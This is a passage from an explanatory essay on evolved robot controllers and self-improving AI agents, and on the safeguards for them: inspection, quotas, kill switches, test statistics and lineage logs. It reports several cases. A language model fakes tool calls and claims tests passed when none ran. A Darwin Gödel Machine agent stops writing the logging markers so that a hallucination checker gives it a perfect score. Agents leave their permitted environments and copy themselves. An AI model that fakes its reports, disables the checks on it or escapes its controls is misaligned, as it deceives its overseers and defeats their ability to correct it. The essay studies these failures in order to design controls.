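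Other recent systems give the language model more information. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) adds visual feedback on the controller's behaviour and reports results comparable to PPO on two standard tasks. *MEMENTO* (2026), which evolves programs for robots, keeps a record of rejected revisions to guide the next ones. It selects programs with an evaluator that also evolves, so a person who wants to know why a program was selected would have to understand the evaluator too.

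### Keeping the designs small

A program of 10,000 lines is not readable just because it is in Python, and evolved programs tend to fill up with useless code unless something prevents it. The simplest remedy is a fixed limit, such as Vanilla's four states. Experimenters can also subtract a penalty for every part of a controller, or select on performance and complexity as two separate objectives. Four invented controllers show the difference:

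| Controller | Score | Parts | Score − 0.1 × parts | Score − 0.5 × parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 89.0 | 65.0 |
| B | 90 | 12 | 88.8 | 84.0 |
| C | 70 | 5 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| D | 88 | 30 | 85.0 | 73.0 |

A narrowly wins with the small penalty, and B wins easily with the larger one. The experimenter has to choose the penalty before knowing how much the extra parts improve performance. Selection on two objectives avoids that choice by keeping every controller that no other beats on both. D drops out because B scores higher with fewer parts. A, B and C remain, and a person can decide whether five more points are worth 48 more parts.

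Evolved programs don't always grow more complex, even without a penalty for complexity. Guo and colleagues scored programs only on their landings, yet the longer search produced a better and shorter program, with 59 lines instead of 80. But one extended run is too little evidence to rely on.

Experimenters can penalize each connection in an evolving neural network. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) studied how networks evolve to be modular, with neurons in groups that have many connections inside them and few between them. A person can study a modular network one group at a time. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) reports that a connection penalty causes modularity to evolve, and extends this finding to hierarchy, in which modules combine into larger structures. In the paper's simulations, hierarchy did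 not evolve without the penalty, even when the task had a hierarchical structure.

The simpler networks that evolved with the cost also performed better and adapted faster to new environments. But a modular network can still be hard to explain, because its modules have no labels such as "attraction" or "stop".

### Do people predict behaviour better?

Claims that a controller is readable are usually based on its form. *EVO-RL* (2020) calls behaviour trees "much easier to interpret" than neural networks, and the summary of *AutoMoDe* calls its controllers "naturally human-readable". Guo and colleagues chose two measures of interpretability, the number of lines and cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program), but reported only the first. Neither measure shows whether someone who reads the program can predict what the craft will do.

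Such counts can mislead, as EvoStick's network shows. It has no memory and no neurons between its inputs and outputs, so each wheel's speed depends on a weighted sum of 24 readings and a constant. Two lines of arithmetic with 50 numbers describe the whole controller. That is much shorter than the 59-line landing program, but few people could predict from the numbers that the robots would drive in circles. Vanilla's diagrams look simple partly because a single word like "attraction" stands for a whole procedure, and a reader who relies on the word has to trust the person who wrote the module.

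People can also misjudge a number they can easily read. Ligot and colleagues designed a tree by hand that kept robots searching only the grey floor. It worked only if one condition gave the right answer every time. When the probability of a right answer was slightly lower, the robots behaved in a radically different and inefficient way. Robots check such conditions ten times a second, so one that is right 95 per cent of the time will give a wrong answer after about two seconds on average. A reader who took 95 per cent to mean "nearly always" would therefore mispredict how the robots behave.

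*Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) gives some evidence that readable controllers have a practical benefit. It describes an evolved behaviour tree for the DelFly Explorer, a 20-gram flying robot with flapping wings. The designer could identify the evolved behaviour in the tree and adapt it on the real robot to reduce the reality gap. This tests readability better than counting nodes does, because the designer had to understand the tree well enough to change it. But a safety inspector seeing the tree for the first time may do much worse than a designer who knows the robot and the task.

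Researchers could test readability by showing people a controller and asking them to predict its behaviour in situations that the trials did not cover. A second group would make the same predictions after seeing only videos of the robot. The difference between the groups' predictions would measure what the readable form adds. Some of the controllers could contain a dangerous mutation like the swapped branches. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) cites ML-PIE, a 2021 method that estimates interpretability for the individual person. Personal estimates make sense because a programmer and a nurse will find different things easy to read. However, someone can find a formula easy to read and still predict its effects wrongly.

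### From one robot to a swarm

Someone who can predict exactly what one robot will do may still not know what 20 will do together. In the task with two black circles, Ligot and colleagues wanted all 20 robots to gather on the same one. The readable controllers made robots search the arena efficiently and stop on black floor, which is easy to understand. But the best median result in simulation was 13 robots on the fuller circle, hardly better than the average of about 12 expected if every robot found a circle and was equally likely to choose either.

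A swarm's behaviour can also depend on details that look unimportant in the rule for one robot. Suppose 12 robots are on one circle and eight on the other. In each time step, a robot that shares its circle with others leaves with a probability that depends on n, the number of robots there, and then joins either circle with equal chance. Compare two rules:

| Probability of leaving | Average number leaving the circle of 12 | Average number leaving the circle of 8 | Effect on the fuller circle |
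|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/√n | 0.35 | 0.28 | shrinks towards an even split |
| 1/n² | 0.08 | 0.13 | keeps growing |

Under both rules, a member of the swarm stays longer when it has more company, but the first rule tends to divide the swarm and the second tends to unite it. The change happens where the probability of leaving falls in proportion to 1/n. A reader can discover this only by doing the arithmetic for the whole group. AutoMoDe's modules include a condition that depends on the number of neighbours, and the search program sets how sharply it responds, so a small change to that one number could have a similar effect.

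*Understandable Controller Extraction from Video Observations of Swarms* (2022) works in the opposite direction, starting from video of a swarm's behaviour and evolving a simple tree to explain it. Each tree combines three actions from a list of nine, such as moving towards the nearest robot or away from neighbours. There are at most 729 combinations, so a computer can simulate a whole swarm with each one. Chocolate has too many possible state machines for any computer to simulate them all, but an inspector needs to simulate only the one that the robots will use, with as many robots as will work together.

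## Observations of machines that change themselves in use

An inspector can simulate a controller before the robots use it, but the result holds only while the controller stays the same. The fear of losing control is mostly about machines that keep changing after release. Nobody appears to have deployed a population of robots that reproduce and evolve. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, Schlak (2026) reports that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber expects robots to build more robots in the future, but that no AI can yet make a complete, improved copy of itself. The nearest cases are programs that rewrite their own code, commercial robots whose maker calls them self-evolving, and computer viruses, which have copied themselves from machine to machine since the 1980s.

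### A program that edits its own code

In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. In practice such proofs are almost never possible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system evolves coding agents, which use a language model to write and repair software. It changes only the code around the model, such as the tools for editing files and the order in which the agent does things.

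Each round works like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score makes an agent more likely to be the parent, and each child it already has makes it less likely.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own attempts at the test tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks, and more if it does well.
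5. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

Suppose an agent's chance of becoming a parent in step 1 is proportional to score / (1 + children). An agent that solves 50 per cent of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 10, while one that solves 30 per cent and has none gets 30. The weaker agent is then three times as likely to be the next parent.

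After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to decide which agents reproduced, so the selection score overstated its ability. Some of the gap was probably luck, since picking the best of many noisy scores favours agents that happened to do well.

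The improvements were mostly ordinary engineering. One agent gained a tool that replaced a chosen piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and others made several attempts and used a language model to pick the best. These changes still helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model, so the agents had inherited something useful in their code. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

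Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. Selection that kept only improvements would have discarded both, as it would have discarded the harmful mutation that came just before EQU in the experiment by Lenski and colleagues. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, the results were worse.

The researchers ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with time limits and restricted network access, and never used them on real software projects. They also kept the benchmarks, the language model and the rules for choosing parents fixed. They monitored the changes to the code, but the system could test a change without a person's approval.

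The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents chose their own next feature, but the system relied on tests that people had supplied. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, which is too strong a claim for this system. His other point, that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results, fits it better.

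### A perfect score from a disabled check

Language models sometimes produce reports of work they haven't done. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record of earlier steps grew very long, it would write a command to run tests, followed by a report that all had passed, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to search for agents that didn't do this.

Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code put special markers in the log. A model that faked a tool call tended to imitate these markers too, so to detect fakes automatically, a checker searched the model's own text for the markers. An agent could score up to 2 points, earning more for fewer fakes and for using real tools throughout.

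In a run of 150 rounds, agent 96 scored 1.67 and had reduced the number of tool calls the model invented. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two changes to the original code, but its code no longer wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The checker looked for imitations of those markers, so it missed the tool calls the model was still inventing.

The archive recorded every agent's code and parentage, so the researchers could trace the perfect score to a single edit, which the paper reproduces. A comment in the new code describes the edit as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which a hurried reviewer might have mistaken for routine tidying of the code. The archive made the fault easy to locate, but someone still had to read the code and realise what the missing markers meant.

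The Decoder wrote that the system "deliberately" removed the markers. A language model wrote the edit, so it was not a random mutation like those in Ofria's organisms. But the edit alone can't show whether the model made it to defeat the check. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. Hiding a test therefore seems to reduce cheating, though it didn't prevent it here.

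Agents could not alter the checker, but it had a weakness because it relied on markers that their own code produced. The archive was more reliable because it lay outside the code that agents could change. A robot that reports its own safety data would have the same weakness as the checker if evolution could also alter its reporting software.

### AlphaEvolve and the systems of 2026

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, evolves programs for a given problem but does not normally rewrite itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person supplies the instructions, a first program and the evaluator. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. Evolved code can therefore do practical work, but a scheduling program it produces does not keep evolving in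 the data centre.

Supplying the evaluator can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. This means people do more than the word "automated" suggests, and that they often don't know exactly what they want to select until they see the first results.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that more of the self-improvement process can change. In the older system, a fixed procedure turned test results into instructions for the next change. The new system puts that procedure in the same program as the agent, so the agent can rewrite it. Agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their performance, which helped them make better changes later. An improvement procedure that evolved on paper-reviewing and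 robotics tasks also worked well for grading mathematics.

The robotics task was to write reward functions, which produce the scores a robot learns from. So a program that had rewritten itself was setting the goal for another machine's training. People still chose the tests for the reward functions and fixed the language models and the number of rounds. The agents ran in a sandbox under human oversight. In the main experiments, agents could not change how the system selected parents, although the researchers tried allowing this separately. The researchers say their results do not show self-improvement that accelerates or continues without limit.

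Other recent systems change what passes between generations. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares agents that attempted the same task to find out which inherited differences helped. It treats source code as the genotype and test results as the phenotype. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) selects two parents and pools their code changes and test records, so a useful discovery can move between lineages. Its origin could then be harder to trace, because an inspector can no longer follow a single line of parents.

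Live-SWE-Agent comes closer to changing itself in use. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it modifies its own tools while working on a software problem. An inspector who approved the agent beforehand would not have seen the tools it made later.

### The robots that Unitree calls self-evolving

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese humanoid robot maker Unitree, announced a "self-evolving" system in a speech in Hangzhou on 22 October 2026. The speech is the original source, though much of the coverage outside China relays an article in the *South China Morning Post*. ITHome's *宇树科技王兴兴：我很害怕浪费每一天* (2026) reports that the system, called Unitree Rehearsal, is still in development. An AI model is supposed to collect research papers, write code, train it in simulation and try it in the real world. An AI model then scores the results, and the next round starts from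 that feedback.

TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026) describes robots that improve "without any input from human engineers", but also says people will still give feedback and assess performance. Lianhe Zaobao's *宇树王兴兴：具身智能最快明年迎ChatGPT时刻* (2026) quotes Unitree's Wang Xingxing as saying that people would only need to give the process an occasional push, tick a box or offer feedback.

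Wang mainly described an automated development department. The controllers learn in simulation, and if Unitree installs a successful one on many robots, those robots all receive the same update. Code can be inherited, in that one version becomes the starting point for the next. The robots do not reproduce or pass on their bodies, and their number depends on how many a factory builds. Wang also uses the word "evolving" loosely. Fortune (2026) quotes him telling Chinese state television in 2025 that AI-driven robots were "evolving at an incredibly fast pace", by which he evidently meant technical progress.

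Wang's account of who evaluates the code changed within two months. In August, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *宇树王兴兴：在推动物理AI机器人模型研发* (2026), AI was to write the control code and people were to evaluate it. In October, the AI was to score the results as well. Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides entra en otra* reports that the evaluation system is separate and takes human input when necessary. The separation matters because an AI evaluator may miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code.

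There is little evidence yet of how well the system works. Xataka considers it closer to a proof of concept, because Unitree still has to show that skills transfer reliably to the real world. Another form of the reality gap appears in the last few centimetres or millimetres of a movement, which Wang identified in August as the main difficulty, since small errors there make the success rate collapse.

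In November Wang conceded that automated self-improvement had progressed more slowly in robotics than in large AI models. But he said that Unitree could manage 10,000 robots for testing, according to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026). If none broke down, that many robots could complete the four-number gait map in about eight hours, compared with almost ten years for one robot. They could also reveal much rarer faults, provided the evaluator recognised them.

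### Self-copying software outside the laboratory

Viruses and worms show what happens when machines reproduce without permission. A virus attaches itself to other programs or files, while a worm spreads between computers by itself. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that reached an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris expected administrators to fake the answer as a defence, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. This made the worm harder to stop, but the extra copies overloaded the computers and made the infection obvious.

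Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, shows how long such software can survive. It checked 250 new web addresses each day for instructions, so defenders blocked the addresses in advance. Its creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. The defenders largely kept the creators from using the worm, but hundreds of thousands of computers still carried it a decade later. Limiting what a machine can do may therefore be much easier than removing every copy of it.

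People wrote the new versions of Conficker, but the defenders created selection pressure, and an observer who knew only the sequence of versions might think that it had evolved to evade control. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so natural variation is rare, and a random change to ordinary machine code usually breaks it. Tom Ray had to design Tierra's programming language so that mutated programs would often still run.

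Polymorphic computer viruses automatically encrypt each copy differently, which helps them get past scanners that look for a fixed pattern but doesn't change what the viruses do. In the 1990s, Microsoft Word sometimes damaged viruses written in its macro language while copying them, and some of the damaged versions could still spread. These mutations were heritable, but they don't seem to have built up into new abilities.

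### Which ingredients were present

| Case | Where copying happens | Source of variation | What is inherited | What determines which versions spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents | in a sandbox | edits by a language model | the agent's code | scores on tests that people chose |
| AlphaEvolve | in a search that people start | edits by a language model | the evolving program | an evaluator, usually supplied by the user |
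| Unitree Rehearsal, as announced | in the company's development system | code written by AI | software, but not bodies | AI scores with some human feedback |
| Viruses and worms | on other people's computers | almost entirely their authors | the program | security flaws and the defenders' response |

Only the viruses and worms reproduced out of their makers' control, and they generated very little useful variation themselves. The coding agents generated plenty, because a language model can change a program a lot without breaking it. The brittleness of ordinary code, which has kept worms from evolving much, is therefore a weaker barrier for programs that can have a language model rewrite them.

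Tests have found that some language-model agents can copy themselves. In 2026, agents also left the environments their developers had permitted, and Schlak reports that one incident at OpenAI went undiscovered for several days. Müller and Boudry disagree about whether such cases foreshadow uncontrolled evolution. Agents that copy themselves and escape will not evolve unless the copies also inherit differences that affect how many of them survive.

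## What inspection, testing and control of reproduction can guarantee

A population of machines can grow without inherited differences, but it cannot evolve. The earliest possible safeguard therefore comes when a computer copies a genotype, before anyone builds a robot from it. Researchers have proposed other safeguards for each later stage of a robot's life. A few limit the harm no matter what evolves, but most depend on how well people understand or test the robots.

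### Copying the genotype

Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, ask whether self-replicating machines should vary at all. They have in mind machines that would build copies of themselves on the Moon from local materials. If every machine builds two more in each generation, the population triples each time, and 13 generations turn one machine into about 1.6 million. The paper compares four ways to produce machines:

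| | Central factory | Machines reproduce by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | ordinary mass production | self-replication without evolution |
| Copies with mutations | evolution with controlled construction | self-replication with evolution |

Ellery and Eiben want self-replication without evolution on the Moon. They rely on error-correcting codes, which engineers also use to protect messages to and from spacecraft. The simplest code stores every bit three times, so a 1 becomes 111. If copying flips one of the three and produces 101, the machine takes a majority vote and restores 111. A mutation survives only if at least two bits flip. If each bit flips with a probability of one in a million, that happens about three times in a trillion.

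More efficient codes add a few check bits instead of two whole copies. The Hamming (7,4) code, for instance, protects four bits with three check bits and can repair any single error among the seven. Engineers can also apply one code on top of another, which reduces errors further but takes more memory. For a genotype of a million bits, the effect would be large:

| Errors per bit copied | Copies with a mutation, per million copies |
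|---|---|
| 1 in a million, typical of spacecraft communications | about 632,000 |
| 1 in a billion, routinely achievable in space systems | about 1,000 |
| 3 in a trillion, from the triple code above | about 3 |
| 1 in a million billion, the paper's desired level | 0.001 on average |

The number of mutations never reaches zero, and Ellery and Eiben accept that on one view they have only "slowed evolution rather than halted it". If two of the three bits flip, the majority vote changes the third to match, and the error correction then preserves the mutation as faithfully as it would have preserved the original.

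*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes an additional check. Before copying its instructions, the machine calculates a number from them, called a checksum, and construction stops if the number is wrong. But the book also repeats a warning that robots could inherit defects without any change to their instructions. A badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same defect, which a checksum would not detect.

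Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, considers a counter that limits how many times a line of machines can copy itself. The counter imitates the caps on human chromosomes, which shorten each time a cell divides until the cell stops dividing. Cancer cells can escape this limit by rebuilding the caps, and Ellery finds that machines with counters are vulnerable to similar uncontrolled copying. Once every intact counter has run out, only machines with broken counters still reproduce.

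In principle, designers could also make machines so brittle that any mutation stops them from reproducing. Ellery and Eiben cite *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), an experiment with the self-copying programs of Avida, as evidence that a program can copy itself without being able to evolve. But evolved robots are poor candidates for this method because, as Freitas and Merkle point out, evolution reaches its designs through a series of small changes, each of which left something that worked.

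All these measures sacrifice adaptation, which is a main reason for evolving robots. *The Next Evolution* argues that no designer could foresee every situation a self-reproducing machine would meet in the real world, so it is easier to let machines learn or evolve. As a compromise, a company could let designs vary only while breeding robots in the laboratory and then manufacture identical copies of the best design, but the copies would not adapt to anything new.

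### Inspecting the design before construction

If designs vary, people can inspect each new genotype before building the robot. At this stage the robot is only a file, so rejecting it wastes no materials and puts nobody at risk. Inspectors can enforce any rule they can check from the file, such as a maximum weight, a ban on blades or a minimum number of obstacle sensors.

It is harder to tell from the file whether the robot will behave safely. An inspector can work out by simple addition that the four-number controller speeds up when it faces a wall. There is no such short cut for a genotype that sets thousands of connection strengths, which is one reason to restrict evolution to readable controllers. Inspecting the genotype also isn't enough if the robot learns after construction, because it may then behave in ways that the genotype doesn't specify.

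Like other imperfect controls, rules based on known dangers can also select for designs that get round them. If inspectors reject every design with a gripper strong enough to crush a hand, but crushing things raises a design's score, designs that crush with a lever or with two weaker grippers will pass and reproduce.

### Building robots in one place

Eiben and colleagues want robots to reproduce only in one or a few central facilities, with a limit on how many robots a facility can build per day. ZME Science quotes Emma Hart, a computer scientist on the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, as calling a central system with a human overseer and a kill switch the "most obvious and effective solution".

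A quota limits the number of robots without anyone having to understand them. If the facility builds ten a day and each lasts two years, there can be at most 10 × 365 × 2 = 7,300. But if the robots evolved to last ten years, there could be 36,500 unless the facility also retired them. A quota also doesn't limit the harm each robot does. And because places in the quota are scarce, it favours robots that are good at getting one, including those that please the operator.

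The limit holds only if nobody can build robots anywhere else. Eiben and colleagues therefore suggest making robots depend on an ingredient whose supply people control, and Hart also wants to limit the available materials. Ellery and Eiben develop this idea for the Moon, where sodium and chlorine are scarce. Their machines would need salt from Earth to make motor magnets, among other things, and tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from a central supply near the lunar south pole. Cutting off either supply would stop reproduction.

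Controlling reproduction by withholding a resource works only if the machines can't find a substitute, stockpile it or salvage it from broken machines. A shortage would favour any design that could do one of these. The method also depends on location. Ellery and Eiben say that withholding salt would not work on Mars, and Ellery thinks that resource control would not apply to self-copying probes sent to other stars.

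Ellery and Eiben reject full centralisation for their project as impractical, although Eiben later recommended central facilities for evolving robots. A central factory would prevent the rapid growth that makes self-replication attractive on the Moon. Most uses of evolved robots don't need such growth, so centralisation is much less of a drawback for them.

### What an off switch turns off

The term "kill switch" can refer to shutting down the whole system or only reproduction. In *Evolution of Things*, Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011) wanted a switch for the whole system, because experimenters could not confine robot companions and other robots that share people's everyday lives to secure facilities. Eiben and colleagues (2021) proposed a switch that shuts down the reproduction centre. This stops evolution if robots can reproduce nowhere else, but robots already in use, including any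 dangerous ones, keep working.

To stop those, every robot needs its own switch, and the switch's design affects what evolves. If robots stop when they receive a radio signal, a mutation that damages the receiver produces a robot that nobody can stop by radio. After a shutdown, only such robots are still running. If robots run only while they receive a signal, the same damage stops the robot at once. A mutation could still bypass the receiver, but a random change is much more likely to break it.

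A shutdown switch also helps only if someone is willing to use it. People may become attached to individual robots, and Eiben and colleagues raise the possibility that they will come to see an evolving population as a form of life, and shutting it down as killing.

### What a clean test record proves

Before a new robot leaves the facility, people can test it. If its true failure rate per trial is p, the chance that it completes N independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

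(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

If a robot completes 3,000 trials without failing, statisticians can use the rule of three to say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent, or ten failures in 10,000 uses. If each trial instead checks a different robot, picked at random from a production run, the same result means that up to about ten machines in 10,000 could be faulty.

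| Clean trials | Highest failure rate (95% confidence) | Time at one minute per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 21 days |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5.7 years |

The 95 per cent means that a robot with a failure rate above the limit would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. It does not mean that the tested robot is 95 per cent likely to be safe. Whether the limit is low enough depends on how the robots are used. With a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each perform 100 tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day.

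### When the rule of three fails

The rule holds only if nobody chose the robot for its results in the same trials, but breeders use those results to choose. Suppose 10,000 designs each fail 2 per cent of the time. The chance that a given design completes 300 trials without failing is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.23 per cent, so about 23 of them will. A breeder who keeps those 23 and applies the rule would conclude that they fail at most 1 per cent of the time, although each fails 2 per cent of the time.

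Fresh trials would expose nearly all of them. But if robots that fail these trials can't reproduce, the trials also become part of selection, and later generations can adapt to them, as Ofria's organisms adapted to his test. Breeders could reserve some trials until they finish breeding. But if the robots then fail and the breeders resume until a population passes, the reserved trials become part of selection too.

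Tests can also understate the failure rate if working conditions differ from test conditions. A robot might tip over every time it crosses a wet floor. If it completes 3,000 trials in a dry hall without failing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on its failure rate. But if 1 per cent of its working trips cross a wet floor, its failure rate at work will be 1 per cent, ten times that limit.

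The rule also applies only to the design that people tested. Every mutated offspring is a new design, and in the altruism experiments a single mutation often changed performance a lot. Repeating 3,000 one-minute trials for each new robot would take 50 hours, more than four times as long as Eiben's estimate of the time needed to build one. Simulated trials would be faster, but the reality gap would make their results less certain.

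Robots that learn at work also change after they have been tested. Ellery and Eiben would prevent this by fixing the connections in each robot's neural network before release. But they acknowledge a dilemma, because no two robots come out exactly alike and their circuits need some adjustment to compensate.

A second check helps most if it catches faults the first one misses. If genotype inspection and newborn testing each miss one dangerous design in ten, together they miss one in 100, provided their mistakes are unrelated. But if both miss the same designs, perhaps because nobody considered how the robots would behave on wet floors, together they still miss one in ten. Over many generations, the dangerous designs that remain will increasingly be those that pass both checks.

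### Checking that values stay the same

Mutation can alter a robot's built-in values, so the facility would also have to verify them in every new robot. Eiben and colleagues, who take the idea of built-in values from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, say this requires new technology that combines unchangeable values with features that can still evolve.

It is easy to check that a piece of code has not changed. If every robot contains the rule "stop if a person is within one metre", the facility can compare each robot's copy with the original, bit by bit. But the effect of the rule depends on the rest of the robot. If the sensors evolve so that they no longer detect people in dark clothing, the robot can drive into someone even though its copy of the rule is unchanged.

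An evolved neural network may have no separate piece of code to compare. Its connections together make the robot stop for people, and a change to any of them could affect whether it stops. The facility then has to test the behaviour, and the rule of three limits how certain it can be that the robot will stop.

### Limits outside the evolved controller

A speed limiter offers protection even if nobody understands the controller. Engineers can put a simple device between the controller and the motors:

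speed sent to the motors = requested speed or the limit, whichever is lower

A moving robot has kinetic energy of ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A 10-kilogram robot limited to half a metre per second on level ground has at most 1.25 joules, compared with 20 joules at two metres per second. People need to understand only the limiter, the motors and the harm such a robot can do at that speed. The limiter stays the same from one generation to the next, so evidence about its reliability accumulates, whereas tests of the controller have to start again with every new design. A limit on the force of an arm or a gripper works the same way.

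The limiter has to be outside the genotype as well as the controller, or mutation could remove it. A central facility could fit it as a sealed, finished part, and it could even be the controlled ingredient that every robot needs.

If bodies evolve, a limit on the motors may not be enough. A joint turning at one radian per second moves the tip of a half-metre arm at half a metre per second, but the tip of a two-metre arm at two. A tall robot that topples gets its speed from gravity, as Sims's simulated creatures did. The facility would also have to limit weight, height and reach, which an inspector can check in the genotype.

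Many kinds of harm require little speed or force. A slow, weak robot can block a fire exit, give a patient the wrong medicine or carry a lit candle under a curtain. Fifty robots that each push with 20 newtons can also push together with 1,000. In such cases, people still have to predict what the robots will do, or restrict where they can go and what they can handle.

Ellery and Eiben write that partial control "is more dangerous than no control" because it creates an illusion of control. This is a fair warning about clean test records, which people can easily mistake for proof of safety. But the claim is too strong for a speed limiter or a quota, which can reduce harm even if people control nothing else.

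### Logs, lineage records and forecasts

People can monitor robots in much more detail than they can monitor animals. Eiben and colleagues suggest logging each robot's communications, actions, sensor readings and internal processes. They propose a mandatory data recorder in every robot, like an aircraft's flight recorder. They also point out that people can record every genotype and a complete family tree.

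Such records can help to prevent a repeat of an accident, though not the first one. Suppose a robot injures someone, and investigators trace the cause to a mutation that first appeared in an ancestor six generations back. If every robot has one parent and two offspring, up to 64 robots in the current generation carry the mutation. The owner can use the family tree to find and recall those robots, and any surviving older relatives that carry it, without withdrawing the whole fleet. This would be harder in embodied evolution, because robots exchange genotypes while they work and each would have to record where its controller came from.

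Logs are useful only if somebody examines them and the evolved controller can't alter them, as the missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine showed. Robots might also stop sending data, and Eiben and colleagues think a mandatory recorder would only partly solve this. Safeguards can also conflict with each other. Ellery and Eiben would give their lunar machines receivers but no transmitters, to stop them from pooling their computing power, but someone would then have to collect the logs in person.

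People can also use logs to predict how a population will evolve. Eiben and colleagues concede that nobody can yet model how robots would evolve in the real world, and that some emergent behaviour may be impossible to predict. But they point out that weather and epidemic forecasts are useful without being accurate in every detail.

Simple forecasts may already be feasible for traits that people measure. If the share of robots that drop out of contact rises from 1.0 to 1.5 to 2.2 per cent over three generations, the odds of a robot dropping out grow by a factor of about 1.5 per generation. At that rate, such robots would be the majority in about ten more generations, which gives people time to act. But a trait that has not yet appeared has no trend to extrapolate. Evolving robots are also harder to forecast than the weather, because the physics of the atmosphere stays the same, while the robots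 can change the behaviour that a model describes. Eiben and colleagues therefore expect that people would have to keep adjusting their control measures to stay ahead.

### Assessing whether a system can evolve

These safeguards take time and money, so regulators have to decide which systems need them. In July 2026 Rana and Singh proposed adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks on AI systems, which mostly cover things like intended use, capability, security and human oversight. An assessor would judge whether a system could become a lineage by looking for the five properties described earlier: new instances, persistent changes, sources of variation, selection pressures and access to the outside world.

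The assessment could identify risks that a capability test would miss. A swarm of simple robots that exchange controllers while they work has all five properties to some degree, although only the controllers reproduce. A much more capable factory robot with a fixed program has access to the outside world but may have none of the other four.

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of everything that successors might inherit, including instructions, memories, tools and merged models. They would allow a system's release only if it runs in a sandbox, with an independent log of its riskier actions, and people can revoke each variant. The system must also pass shutdown tests, set in advance, under conditions that differ from its training, and it must not obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision.

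The proposal is a short letter with no data and no trial of the assessment. It does not explain how to measure the five properties, how to combine them into a rating, or what rating should trigger controls. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but their release conditions contain no numbers. Two assessors might also disagree about whether a controller that replaces another counts as a new instance. Researchers could test the assessment by asking several assessors to rate the same systems independently, and then checking in contained experiments whether the systems with high ratings evolve more.

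The shutdown tests would have the same limits as any other test. A system that had shut down successfully 300 times might still fail to respond to one command in 100, and even that figure would be unreliable if breeders had used those tests to select systems.

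## Responsibility and law for machines that change after design

A robot that has passed every test can still cause damage, and somebody then has to answer for it. For an ordinary machine, that is usually the manufacturer or the operator. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that a machine that learns can do harm for which nobody deserves the blame, because nobody had enough control over it or could foresee enough of its behaviour. He called this problem the responsibility gap.

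As Maternowska (2023) recounts in *Dylematy etyczne związane z ewolucją robotów*, Matthias's argument explicitly includes machines based on genetic algorithms. He argued that the makers and operators of such machines cannot in principle predict the machines' behavior, so it would be unfair to hold them morally responsible. Society must then either give up the machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

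The claim about prediction is too strong for evolved robots. In the altruism experiments, people could forecast which populations would share food without understanding any of their networks. A company may foresee that its robots will sometimes cause damage, even if it can't say which robot or when. Maternowska reports a more recent view that the responsibility gap comes from opacity, complexity and unpredictability in general, not specifically from learning. An evolved controller could therefore create a gap even if it never changes after release.

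### A robot that pulls down a wall

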